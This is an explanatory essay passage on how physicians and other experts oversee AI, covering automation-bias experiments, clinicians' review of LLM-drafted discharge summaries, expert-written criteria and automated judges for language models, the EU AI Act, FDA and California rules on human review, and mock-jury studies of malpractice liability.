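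People in the first of these groups had often written down the right answer and then changed it. In the last block, every change made to match the AI replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

The experiment does not establish that cognitive forcing did harm. The groups' results over the four blocks differed significantly, but individual scores varied so much that the 12.5-point gap in the last block has a margin of error of about 14 points. The experiment is still evidence against the assumption that making a judgement first is enough to protect people from wrong advice.

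An earlier study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), had a similar result. General practitioners diagnosed skin lesions, saw advice from a fictitious AI and then diagnosed them again. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence went up slightly.

Schlicker and colleagues think cognitive forcing may still work in other tasks, or after training that clarifies the overseer's role. Their participants had a single sound to judge, so thinking about it first could not reveal much new evidence. A physician with a full patient file might find, and keep relying on, a fact that contradicts the AI.

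### Why physicians may doubt themselves first

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates the difficulty with an AI that is right in 90% of cases and a doctor who is right in 80%. If their errors are independent and each case has two possible answers, they will disagree on 26 out of 100 cases, and the AI will be right in 18 of those. A doctor who overrules the AI in every disagreement will lower the accuracy of the final decisions from 90% to 80%. To improve on the AI, the doctor has to overrule it mostly in the other eight cases.

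The right response to a disagreement changes as the AI gets worse. The table pairs the same doctor with the AI at each of the experiment's four levels of AI accuracy.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in 100 cases | Doctor right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26 | 8 | 18 |
| 60% | 44 | 32 | 12 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 0% | 80 | 80 | 0 |

When a doctor disagrees with the AI and has no other information, they should usually defer to it if it is 90% accurate, but keep their own judgement if it is 60% accurate. The doctor can't see the AI's accuracy, but can see disagreements becoming more frequent, which is a useful warning that its accuracy may have fallen.

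More frequent disagreements could also mean that the doctor is getting worse, rather than the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that many participants thought their own performance was declining. Among those who judged before seeing the AI's answer, confidence in the first answer fell from block to block, even though those answers remained as accurate as before. The researchers think the AI's reported accuracy of 96% may have led participants to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI.

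This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Schlicker and colleagues report that confidence fell faster than trust, meaning that the drop in confidence was statistically clear by the third block and the drop in trust only by the fourth. Over the whole experiment, the two fell by almost the same amount, confidence in the final answers from 3.39 to 3.04 and trust from 3.40 to 3.03. Participants rated trust only twice per block, and these ratings varied more between people, so a drop in trust was harder to detect. Confidence might also have fallen after 40 difficult recordings even if the AI had not got worse. The experiment had no group whose AI stayed at 90% to test this. The researchers call the interpretation tentative.

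### Two standards for successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose two definitions of successful oversight. Under the first, the person and the AI together must do better than the AI alone, which tests whether it was worth adding the person. Under the second, they must do no worse than the person would unassisted, which tests whether it was worth giving the person the AI.

| Block | AI alone | Participants with AI | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than unassisted? |
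|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 60% | Above 60% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 50% | Above 50% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0% | 58% | Yes | No |

Treating the standards as alternatives, as Schlicker and colleagues do, is far too generous, because oversight then counts as successful in every block. By the last block, the first standard was so low that participants could have met it by tossing a coin. In the first block, participants met the second standard even though the AI would have done better without them.

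A hospital would reasonably want to meet both standards, since otherwise it could get better results by removing either the person or the AI. None of the four blocks meets both. The hospital would have to remove the person in the first block and the AI in the other three, which is difficult because it would need to know when the AI had changed, and the participants were supposed to notice that.

The second standard could also become easier to meet over time. Physicians who rely on an AI for years may get less practice and become less accurate without it, which would lower the unassisted accuracy that the standard uses for comparison. A hospital could avoid this by measuring unassisted accuracy before it introduces the AI and keeping that figure as the baseline.

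Schlicker and colleagues cite an observational study of colonoscopy as evidence that such a loss of skill is a risk, but their own experiment was too short to test it. They suggest that having physicians judge first may help preserve their skill, though it takes extra time. It would also leave a record of how often physicians and the AI disagree before either influences the other. In the invented example above, the disagreement rate rises from 26% to 44% when the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, so a hospital that tracked it could investigate even if no physician had noticed a problem.

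### How far the result applies

The experiment isolated one small part of a physician's work. Participants had no patient to examine and no vital signs or medical history, any of which might have exposed a wrong recommendation. They also had no other patients waiting and could replay the sound as often as they wanted, so they had more time to catch errors than they would in a real clinic.

The blocks always came in the same order, and the AI went from good to useless within 40 recordings. A real classifier may fail more slowly, fail only for some patients, or recover and fail again. The experiment doesn't show whether physicians would notice any of these failures.

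Another reason the last block is hard to interpret is that the AI's accuracy and the match between sound and picture changed at the same time. Unassisted accuracy held steady, which suggests that the wrong pictures alone did not make participants misjudge the sounds. But the pictures may still have made them less confident and more willing to accept the AI's answer.

The participants' experience matters most in judging what the study shows about domain experts. Nearly half reported no professional experience, and the average self-rating for skill at listening to hearts was in the middle of the scale. Accounting for experience and self-rated skill did not change the results, but with only 11 experienced physicians, the study could easily have missed a real advantage for, say, senior cardiologists.

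### Physicians who could see the outcomes

Schlicker's participants never got the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians immediate feedback, but most still did not discover that an AI was wrong.

The researchers recruited people online who said they worked as doctors. After excluding those who failed attention checks, they analysed the answers of the remaining 223 (105 in one experiment and 118 in another). Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

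Recovery rates did not depend on the patients' labels. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the difference between the two recovery rates, which is 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

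| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 68 | 47 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions could make the labels look right. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover and 48% of the others, simply because more of the first group got the drug. A physician who compared the overall recovery rates would see the pattern the AI had predicted. The pneumonia records were misleading in a similar way, since asthmatics did well because of the care they received. To test the labels in the experiment, the physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, and 70% of them recovered in both.

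That mechanism can't explain the second experiment, where the two groups recovered equally often. The physicians withheld the drug from about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients, and around 13 of those would have recovered anyway. These recoveries were ample evidence that the drug was unnecessary, yet the physicians rated it as moderately effective.

Only part of this error can be attributed to the AI, because people tend to overrate a useless treatment when most patients get better regardless, and the experiment had no group of physicians who worked without labels. That part is the difference of about 20 points between the two groups of patients, who were identical apart from the label.

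Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern a year earlier among anonymous internet users, so medical training seems to have offered little protection. They also consider a kinder interpretation, which is that physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no warning that the AI was untested. This is a fair defence of how the physicians gave out the drug at first, but it is less convincing for their final ratings, because by then each had seen 60 outcomes.

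The study is only moderately good evidence about medical practice. Real physicians have a patient's history and their own knowledge of the disease, so they would find it easier to doubt a label that conflicts with both. The result matters more for new treatments and rare diseases, where physicians know little and a classification may determine who gets treated.

### Errors physicians catch and errors they miss

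A physician can check each statement in a document written by a language model against the patient's records. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department in which this checking worked well for one kind of error and badly for another. The researchers randomised 153 children to discharge documents that either staff prepared from a standard template or a language model drafted for clinicians to check. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

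The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 statements that the model had added without support in the records, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly.

The difference makes sense, because an invented symptom stands out to somebody who has just seen the child. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice, since it comes from something in the notes and usually produces a real medical term. For example, "RA" after an oxygen reading means "room air", but it can also stand for "rheumatoid arthritis". To catch such an error, the reviewer has to read a familiar-looking phrase closely enough to see that it doesn't fit.

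Yesil concludes that the number of edits is a poor measure of safety. A hospital that saw clinicians changing 83% of drafts might think they were checking carefully, even though nearly three-quarters of the wrong expansions remained. To find those errors, somebody has to compare the original drafts and the final documents with the patients' records.

The review met the first of Schlicker and colleagues' standards because it removed 24 of these 44 errors. The second standard requires the final documents to be no worse than those written without AI, and the reported results are consistent with that. Families understood both kinds of document about equally well, and the researchers rated none of the remaining discrepancies in either group as seriously consequential. But the study had only 58 AI-drafted documents, so even though none had a serious error, the true rate could still be up to about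 5% of such documents, which would be a lot for a busy emergency department.

Other clinicians have done much worse than those in the emergency department. Ashoo (2026) reports in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* on a study in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, by then an old model. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. The cases were simulated, so the clinicians had no patient of their own to compare the text with, and their inexperience may also have made the errors harder to catch.

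Training physicians to use AI does not remove the problem either. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a trial in Lahore with 44 physicians. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to judge a model's output, and each then diagnosed six written cases. Those whose AI gave wrong advice in three of the cases averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose AI was accurate throughout. In one case, the signs and a blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle disease, but the AI suggested the fatal nerve disease ALS and cited a muscle test that was not in the file.

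Every participant in the trial had taken the training course, so the trial can't support Ashoo's conclusion that training made no difference to automation bias. Untrained physicians might have done even worse.

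## Experts writing and applying the tests for language models

A language model may write a page of advice where a credit model gives a single number. Two good answers to the same question may share hardly a sentence, so a program can't mark an answer by comparing it with one stored correct answer. An answer can also fail by leaving something out. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) counts it as an error when an answer omits a fact that a competent expert would consider necessary for the task.

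Experts have to define a good answer before anybody can test for one. They write reference answers, which show what a good answer looks like, and scoring criteria, which list what an answer should include or avoid. They then grade a sample of the model's answers. Experts rarely have time to grade every answer, so developers often use a second language model, called an automated judge, to apply the criteria to the rest. The developers then ask experts to check the judge's grades.

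### Writing criteria for a teaching-advice chatbot

Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, describe how a team at an American university involved domain experts in designing and evaluating a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. Szymanski joined the team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 and observed its work for 70.8 hours. She also interviewed its three developers and the domain experts, most of whom were consultants at the university's teaching centre.

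The developers first needed reference answers. They considered recording real consultations, but this might have discouraged lecturers from speaking openly. Staged conversations with four participants produced too little material. The developers then built a simulator in which a language model played a lecturer with a problem and an expert typed advice. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, produced more than 130 dialogues.

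These were still too few for training, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on them. The team didn't have time to check the synthetic dialogues directly and evaluated only the chatbot it had trained on them.

The experts found the simulator tiring. One could manage only two or three dialogues in a sitting because the simulated lecturers kept raising similar problems, and this expert began choosing the more interesting ones. A set of reference answers built this way may not cover the dull questions that lecturers ask most often.

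The developers drafted the scoring criteria from online guides to good practice, but found the result too generic. They held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. The experts edited the draft, compared the chatbot's replies with the automated judge's scores, and tried the chatbot.

Several experts had trouble understanding the task. They were supposed to evaluate the criteria the judge used to evaluate the chatbot, but they kept describing what they wanted from the chatbot instead. The judge's role became clear only when they saw how it scored sample replies and explained the scores. They could then see where its scores differed from their own and try to reword the criteria. One expert suggested letting them change a criterion and immediately see new scores, but they could not do this, and their edits remained minor.

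The team next asked experts to grade replies, but reading whole conversations, deciding which criteria applied and justifying every score proved too tedious. The developers took over the grading because they believed the workshops had taught them how experts would apply the criteria. They also adjusted the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own. The judge therefore partly reproduced the developers' idea of expert judgement, and Szymanski and colleagues give no figures for how accurate that idea was.

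The technical lead suspected that a criterion was unimportant if most replies got a perfect score on it. This is reasonable when comparing two models, but risky in an audit. Nearly every reply should meet a criterion such as "does not recommend humiliating a student", and a team that dropped it would not notice if a later version of the chatbot failed it.

Some experts worried about giving their knowledge away. One described handing over "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might take their job. Most doubted that a chatbot could replace them, because lecturers bring them sensitive problems in confidence. They trusted the project because colleagues ran it, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a company. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that consent forms state whether developers will use experts' contributions for training, evaluation or deployment. They also suggest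 licences that limit later use, and authorship or shared rights for experts whose contributions have lasting value.

The study shows how much people who aren't experts can contribute to an expert-written test, but it covers only one team at one university. Nobody measured how much the experts improved the criteria, though the project manager guessed that the developers' version would rate six out of ten and the experts' version nine.

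### Agreement beyond chance

The usual way to check an automated judge is to have experts grade some of the same replies and count how often the grades match. This percentage can be misleading when most replies are good, for example if an expert and a judge each pass 90 of 100 replies.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Expert fails | 6 | 4 | 10 |
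| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 88 replies, which sounds good. But two graders who each passed 90% of replies at random would agree on about 82, since both would pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both would fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. In the example it is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. It is low because the judge failed only four of the ten replies that the expert failed. A useless judge that passed everything would agree with the expert more often, on 90 replies, but its kappa would be 0.

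Kappa also depends on how many replies pass. If the expert and the judge each passed half of them, chance agreement would be only 50%, and the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

### Financial analysts who disagree with one another

In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (July 2026) tested language models on a task that takes professionals many hours. Each model received three years of a company's accounts and had to build a spreadsheet estimating the company's value.

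The researchers first tested whether one analyst's spreadsheet could serve as the answer key. They took 65 companies that two or three analysts had valued independently, and graded each analyst's work against a colleague's on up to nine figures. In the median comparison, a third of the figures matched within the usual tolerances. Agreement ranged from 66% of comparisons for the risk-free interest rate, which analysts can largely read off the market, to 13% for the company's overall cost of capital, which takes more judgement. Grading against a single analyst's spreadsheet would therefore mark much competent work as wrong.

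Lu and colleagues instead use 56 criteria of three kinds. Code checks 29 that have definite answers, such as whether the balance sheet balances. Four use numerical rules, including ranges drawn from professional practice. An automated judge, Claude Opus 4.8, grades the other 23 from 0 to 2. For example, an investment memo scores 0 if its risks are generic and 1 if they are specific. To score 2, it must link the risks to the assumptions in the spreadsheet and estimate their effect.

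Some faults also cap the total score. One spreadsheet passed 96% of its criteria, but its balance sheet failed to balance in all five forecast years, so it could score no more than 40 out of 100.

To check the judge, three experts independently graded 460 cases using the same criteria.

| Comparison | Same score | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and expert consensus | 86.7% | 0.81 |
| Experts with one another | 89.4% | 0.85 |

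Weighted kappa treats a disagreement between scores of 0 and 2 as worse than one between 0 and 1. The paper does not give the chance agreement, but a value of about 30% in the simple kappa formula would produce both kappas. For the judge, (0.867 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.81. This suggests that agreement was not high merely because nearly every case deserved the same score.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the judge matches the consensus almost as well as the experts match one another. This comparison favours the judge, because the consensus of three people varies less than one person's opinion. If each expert independently answered a yes-or-no question correctly 94.4% of the time, two experts would agree on 89.4% of cases, but a fourth expert would agree with the majority of the other three on 93.6%. By that standard, the judge would disagree with the consensus about twice as often as another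 expert would.

The researchers received only aggregate figures from this audit, so they could not examine the cases the judge got wrong. They also could not explain why the results for the three groups of criteria average 86.2%, not 86.7%, but the difference is only about two cases and hardly matters. Agreement was lowest for valuation, at 82.9%, which matters more because analysts also disagree a great deal about valuation.

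The team also had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, judge part of the results. The two judges gave the same score only 73.5% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was stricter, but they ranked the language models in nearly the same order. An automated judge may therefore be good enough to compare models even if its score for a particular spreadsheet is doubtful.

The best evidence for the scoring system as a whole comes from 55 people who did the same task. Senior analysts averaged 88.3 points, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2, so the scores reflect professional experience. The best language model, Claude Fable 5, scored 53.4.

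### Physicians' criteria for health advice

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is a much larger set of expert-written criteria. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries, helped create it. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, an average of nearly ten per conversation. Each conversation has its own criteria, which might require certain facts or penalise jargon, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

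Physicians did not always agree on which criteria belonged in the lists. AiNews reports that OpenAI released a separate set of 3,671 conversations with only the criteria that a majority of several physicians considered appropriate. This filter removes one physician's unusual criteria, but a majority can be as small as two out of three. Physicians may also agree that an answer should "explain when to seek urgent care" but disagree about whether a particular answer does.

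Average scores can hide dangerous answers. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the best models' average score on HealthBench had doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they were still unreliable in emergencies. Those models are now well behind the best available.

In April 2026, OpenAI released *HealthBench Professional*, a harder successor to HealthBench for questions that clinicians ask at work. At least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each conversation in three phases. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 outperformed physicians who had unlimited time and web access. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and its October safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes results for HealthBench and a separate mental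 health benchmark.

The April result shows that experts can write a test on which a model beats other experts. This can happen because it is often easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. The result also depends on what earns points. A physician writing for a colleague may leave out something obvious and lose a point, while a model that mentions everything gets full marks. OpenAI also chose the conversations partly because they were difficult for its own models, so the scores don't show how often a model goes wrong in ordinary use.

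### Physiotherapists looking for intuition

Numerical scores can also miss what experts dislike about an answer. In *Intelligence without intuition*, Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner (2026) asked five Austrian physiotherapists to rate three language models on five published cases of low-back pain. The models had to suggest diagnostic tests, reach a diagnosis and plan treatment.

Every model's median score was 8 or 9 out of 10 on every measure, but the written comments were more critical. The physiotherapists praised the models' clear structure but described the reasoning as checklist-like and said the patient seemed to be missing from it. They mentioned intuition most often when asked how the models' reasoning differed from their own. They said they would weigh several explanations flexibly, adjust treatment to the patient's reactions, and cut the models' long lists of treatments to three or four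 per phase.

The finding is plausible, but the study could hardly have shown otherwise. The models received a written summary and gave one reply, so they could not observe a patient or adjust to the patient's reactions. The physiotherapists knew that they were reading a machine's work, and one question asked them how it differed from theirs. They had no colleagues' answers to compare it with. They might also have thought that a human expert's written treatment plan lacked "gut feeling" if they had believed a machine wrote it.

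The physiotherapists also disagreed with one another. Knauer and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters consistently score the same answers higher and close to 0 when they don't. The correlation was 0.12 overall and 0.00 for quality of reasoning, the study's main measure, even though that measure had the most detailed instructions. One reason may be that nearly all the scores were high, which left few differences for the raters to agree on. Knauer and colleagues also point out that physiotherapists have no consensus on how to manage low-back pain.

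This was a pilot study with five raters from one institution, one of whom skipped the main measure. The researchers estimate that detecting a one-point difference between models would take about 23 raters. The models date from mid-2025. The study is more useful as a warning about the method, because a developer who calibrated an automated judge to these scores would train it to give nearly everything an 8 or a 9.

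### Judges that copy a panel of experts

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Forum AI, argues for using automated judges, which the company builds. It argues that experts are too scarce to review every answer, and that their judgement is most reliable when they turn it into explicit procedures. In Forum AI's method, senior experts explain their reasoning about real examples, and the company turns the explanations into written standards. Other experts use the standards to grade a sample, and developers adjust the judge until it reproduces those grades.

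Goldfarb and colleagues measured the agreement between two experts on AI answers about the news. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, and considered 0.67 the minimum acceptable value.

| Question | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge matches expert consensus |
|---|---|---|
| What type of source is this? | 0.83 | 79% |
| Is the source state-controlled? | 0.69 | 97% |
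| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.72 | 86% |
| If not, which way does it lean? | 0.65 | 78% |

The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because few of the sources were state-controlled. The judge also did worse when it scored an answer's sources as a whole than when it scored single sources. Its overall scores correlated with the experts' scores at only 0.37.

Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to write their own standards without expert help. The calibrated judge agreed with experts about which sources were bad much more closely (a kappa of 0.79) than the agents' versions did (0.03 and 0.30). They conclude that capable models can't replace expert guidance. But the agents did not have the experts' definition of a bad source, which included all commercial and informal ones. The comparison shows that a judge must be given a panel's standards to reproduce them, but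 it provides little evidence about whether those standards are right.

The main objection to automated judges is that comparing them with a panel of experts can't reveal a mistake that the panel shares. Suppose nobody on a panel of teaching experts thinks about deaf students, so the criteria don't mention them. The chatbot recommends activities that deaf students can't follow, and the judge approves 10,000 such replies. When the experts check a sample against their criteria, they agree with the judge every time, so kappa, which measures agreement, could be a perfect 1.

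Supporters can fairly reply that the experts would have made the same mistake grading all 10,000 replies themselves, but a person reading replies may notice a problem that is not on the list. The dermatologists who audited skin-cancer classifiers could report a pink tint because they described differences in their own words. The model that judged the financial spreadsheets had instructions to score one criterion at a time and ignore everything else. For 22 of 25 industries, it had also drafted the rules for which criteria apply, so an error about an industry could affect both the test and the grading.

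Automated judges can also hide disagreement. Forum AI's method gives every case a single correct label, by majority vote if necessary, so a judge may give a confident answer where experts are divided. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to label ambiguous cases in future. They add that another equally qualified panel might have set different standards. The most direct test would be to have a second panel write its own criteria and see how many of the judge's verdicts change.

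Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, recommend that reviewers be independent, that they not know which result they are looking at, and that their material include negative controls, meaning cases that a good reviewer should reject. The paper concerns methods for explaining models and does not test automated judges, but experts are scarce in that work too, and the same precautions would help here. In one study of heart disease, biologists reviewed gene interactions that a model had ranked highly, mixed with random and middle-ranked ones. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five interactions the method had suggested.

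A developer could test a judge in a similar way by planting replies with known errors and counting how many it catches. Experts should grade the same replies, since they miss errors too. Clinicians, for example, missed wrongly expanded abbreviations in AI-drafted discharge documents. The experts should grade before they see the judge's verdict, so that it doesn't influence their grades. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people audit shopping chatbots and found that the auditors often accepted AI-drafted assessments with little change.

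Sanchez and Yu would direct experts' limited time to borderline and high-risk cases. Experts should also use some of it to read a random sample of the replies the judge has approved, without a checklist. If they read 200 of 10,000 approved replies and find no serious fault, the true rate of serious faults could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 replies. This is a modest assurance, but unlike a high kappa, it covers faults that the criteria leave out, provided the experts recognise them. Finding faults that experts would not recognise requires following what happens to the people who take the advice.

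## What laws and institutions require of the expert reviewer

Lawmakers and regulators often require a competent person to review a model's output in case it is wrong. American bank supervisors did this with their principle of "effective challenge". The European Union, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and California also rely on human reviewers, but they differ on what a reviewer must be able to do and who must make it possible for the reviewer to do it.

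### Three rules that rely on a competent reviewer

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring and many medical devices. Article 14 requires the company that develops such a system to design it so that reviewers can understand its capacities and limitations, detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", stay aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or hospital, to choose reviewers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

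Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act requires developers to collect data on how their systems perform after launch, and organisations to monitor the systems they use. Neither duty includes counting the errors reviewers catch. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", so a regulator could ask for evidence, but it sets no test for this. The physicians who used the failing heart-sound classifier could override every recommendation but still accepted many of the wrong ones.

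The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, exempts some decision-support software from FDA regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let a health professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. In its current guidance, from January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's inputs, its logic and the data behind it.

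The condition determines which software the FDA regulates. It does not require clinicians to review anything, or anyone to measure whether they do. It also assumes that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it, but heat maps did little to help the clinicians in Jabbour's study resist a biased model. Software that analyses medical images or signals does not qualify for the exemption, so the exemption would not cover the X-ray, skin-cancer and heart-sound models in the earlier cases.

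**California's SB 1120**, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may make that decision. They must first consider the patient's history and circumstances and the requesting doctor's recommendation.

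SB 1120 comes closest to requiring a measurement, because insurers must periodically review the software's performance, use and outcomes. But it does not require them to check the reviewers separately, so an insurer might not find out about a physician who breaks the law by agreeing with every suggested refusal after a glance. To detect this, the insurer could look at how quickly each reviewer decides and how often patients win on appeal.

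| Rule | What the reviewer must be able to do | Who must make it possible | Must anyone measure whether the review works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and override it | The developer, through design; the organisation using it, through staffing and training | No, only how the system performs |
| FDA condition | Review the basis for a recommendation | The software developer | No |
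| SB 1120 | Decide medical necessity from the patient's own circumstances | The insurer | No, only the software's performance, use and outcomes |

### When the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong

A reviewer with the authority to override a model may still hesitate for fear of a lawsuit. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* on mock-jury research that gives doctors some reason for this fear. Michael Bernstein of Brown University led the study, which appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

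For *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, Cheng and Shroff (2025) recruited 1,334 American adults and described two lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist had missed a lung cancer and the patient died. Participants answered a single question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" A "no" counted as siding with the patient or family who sued.

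The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. The table shows, for four of the five conditions, the share who sided with the plaintiff.

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
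| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Support for the plaintiff was about 17 points higher in the brain bleed case and 14 points higher in the cancer case when an AI found the abnormality than when no AI was used. When the AI missed it, support did not differ significantly from the cases without AI unless participants also learned the AI's error rate.

In the fifth condition, the AI found the abnormality, but participants learned that half of its positive results are false alarms. Participants who knew the AI's error rates were less likely to side with the plaintiff. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and have more sympathy for the radiologist once they know it doesn't.

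That explanation fits the false alarm rate better than it fits the 1% figure. An AI whose negative results are right 99% of the time is very reliable, so participants may have concluded that the abnormality was hard to see and that any careful radiologist could have missed it.

### How this could discourage overrides

Suppose an AI flags 100 scans in which a radiologist sees no bleed, and five of the patients do have one. If the radiologist overrides every flag, they miss all five bleeds. If those five patients sue and juries decide as the participants did, the radiologist will lose three or four of the cases, compared with about three without the AI. The radiologist could avoid these lawsuits by ordering a follow-up scan for all 100 patients. Of those scans, 95 would be unnecessary, but patients and insurers would bear most of the cost.

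Finding five bleeds may well justify 95 extra scans, but the radiologist's personal incentive would be much the same if only one patient in 1,000 had a bleed. Bernstein warns of this kind of "defensive medicine", in which clinicians order tests to protect themselves.

If the AI wrongly says a scan is normal and the radiologist agrees, the radiologist fares no worse in court for missing a bleed than they would have without AI. Agreeing with the AI therefore looks safer than overriding it, at least in lawsuits over missed disease. The study did not test what happens when a radiologist follows a false alarm and the patient suffers from needless treatment.

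The participants also received far less information than a real jury, and they did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate. The study did not measure what radiologists do. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (2026) describes NHS interviews in which radiologists were at first slightly wary of disagreeing with a program that prioritised chest X-rays, but soon became comfortable overriding it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, and only two said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. Fear of lawsuits could discourage overrides, but these two studies give little sign that it usually does.

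### The same treatment, with and without the AI's support

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the pattern extends to treatment decisions and to countries without juries. The study surveyed 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. It also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts usually rely on a court-appointed medical expert.

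Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer who had been harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli and colleagues group their results by what the AI recommended. Regrouping them by the dose the patient received shows how much difference the AI's support made.

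| Participants | Dose given | AI recommended it | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

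Americans rated a doctor 0.42 points more reasonable for following the AI's advice than for going against it, whether the dose was standard or nonstandard. Among the German physicians, the AI's support made a clear difference only for the nonstandard dose, raising the rating by 0.76 points. This is somewhat worrying for expert audits, because the AI's approval made an unusual treatment look as reasonable as the usual one to the kind of people who advise German courts.

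Tacconelli and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that liability need not stop doctors from using AI. They add that a doctor who wants to avoid liability has a strong incentive to follow an AI that recommends standard care. An earlier American survey from March 2020, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, found the same pattern.

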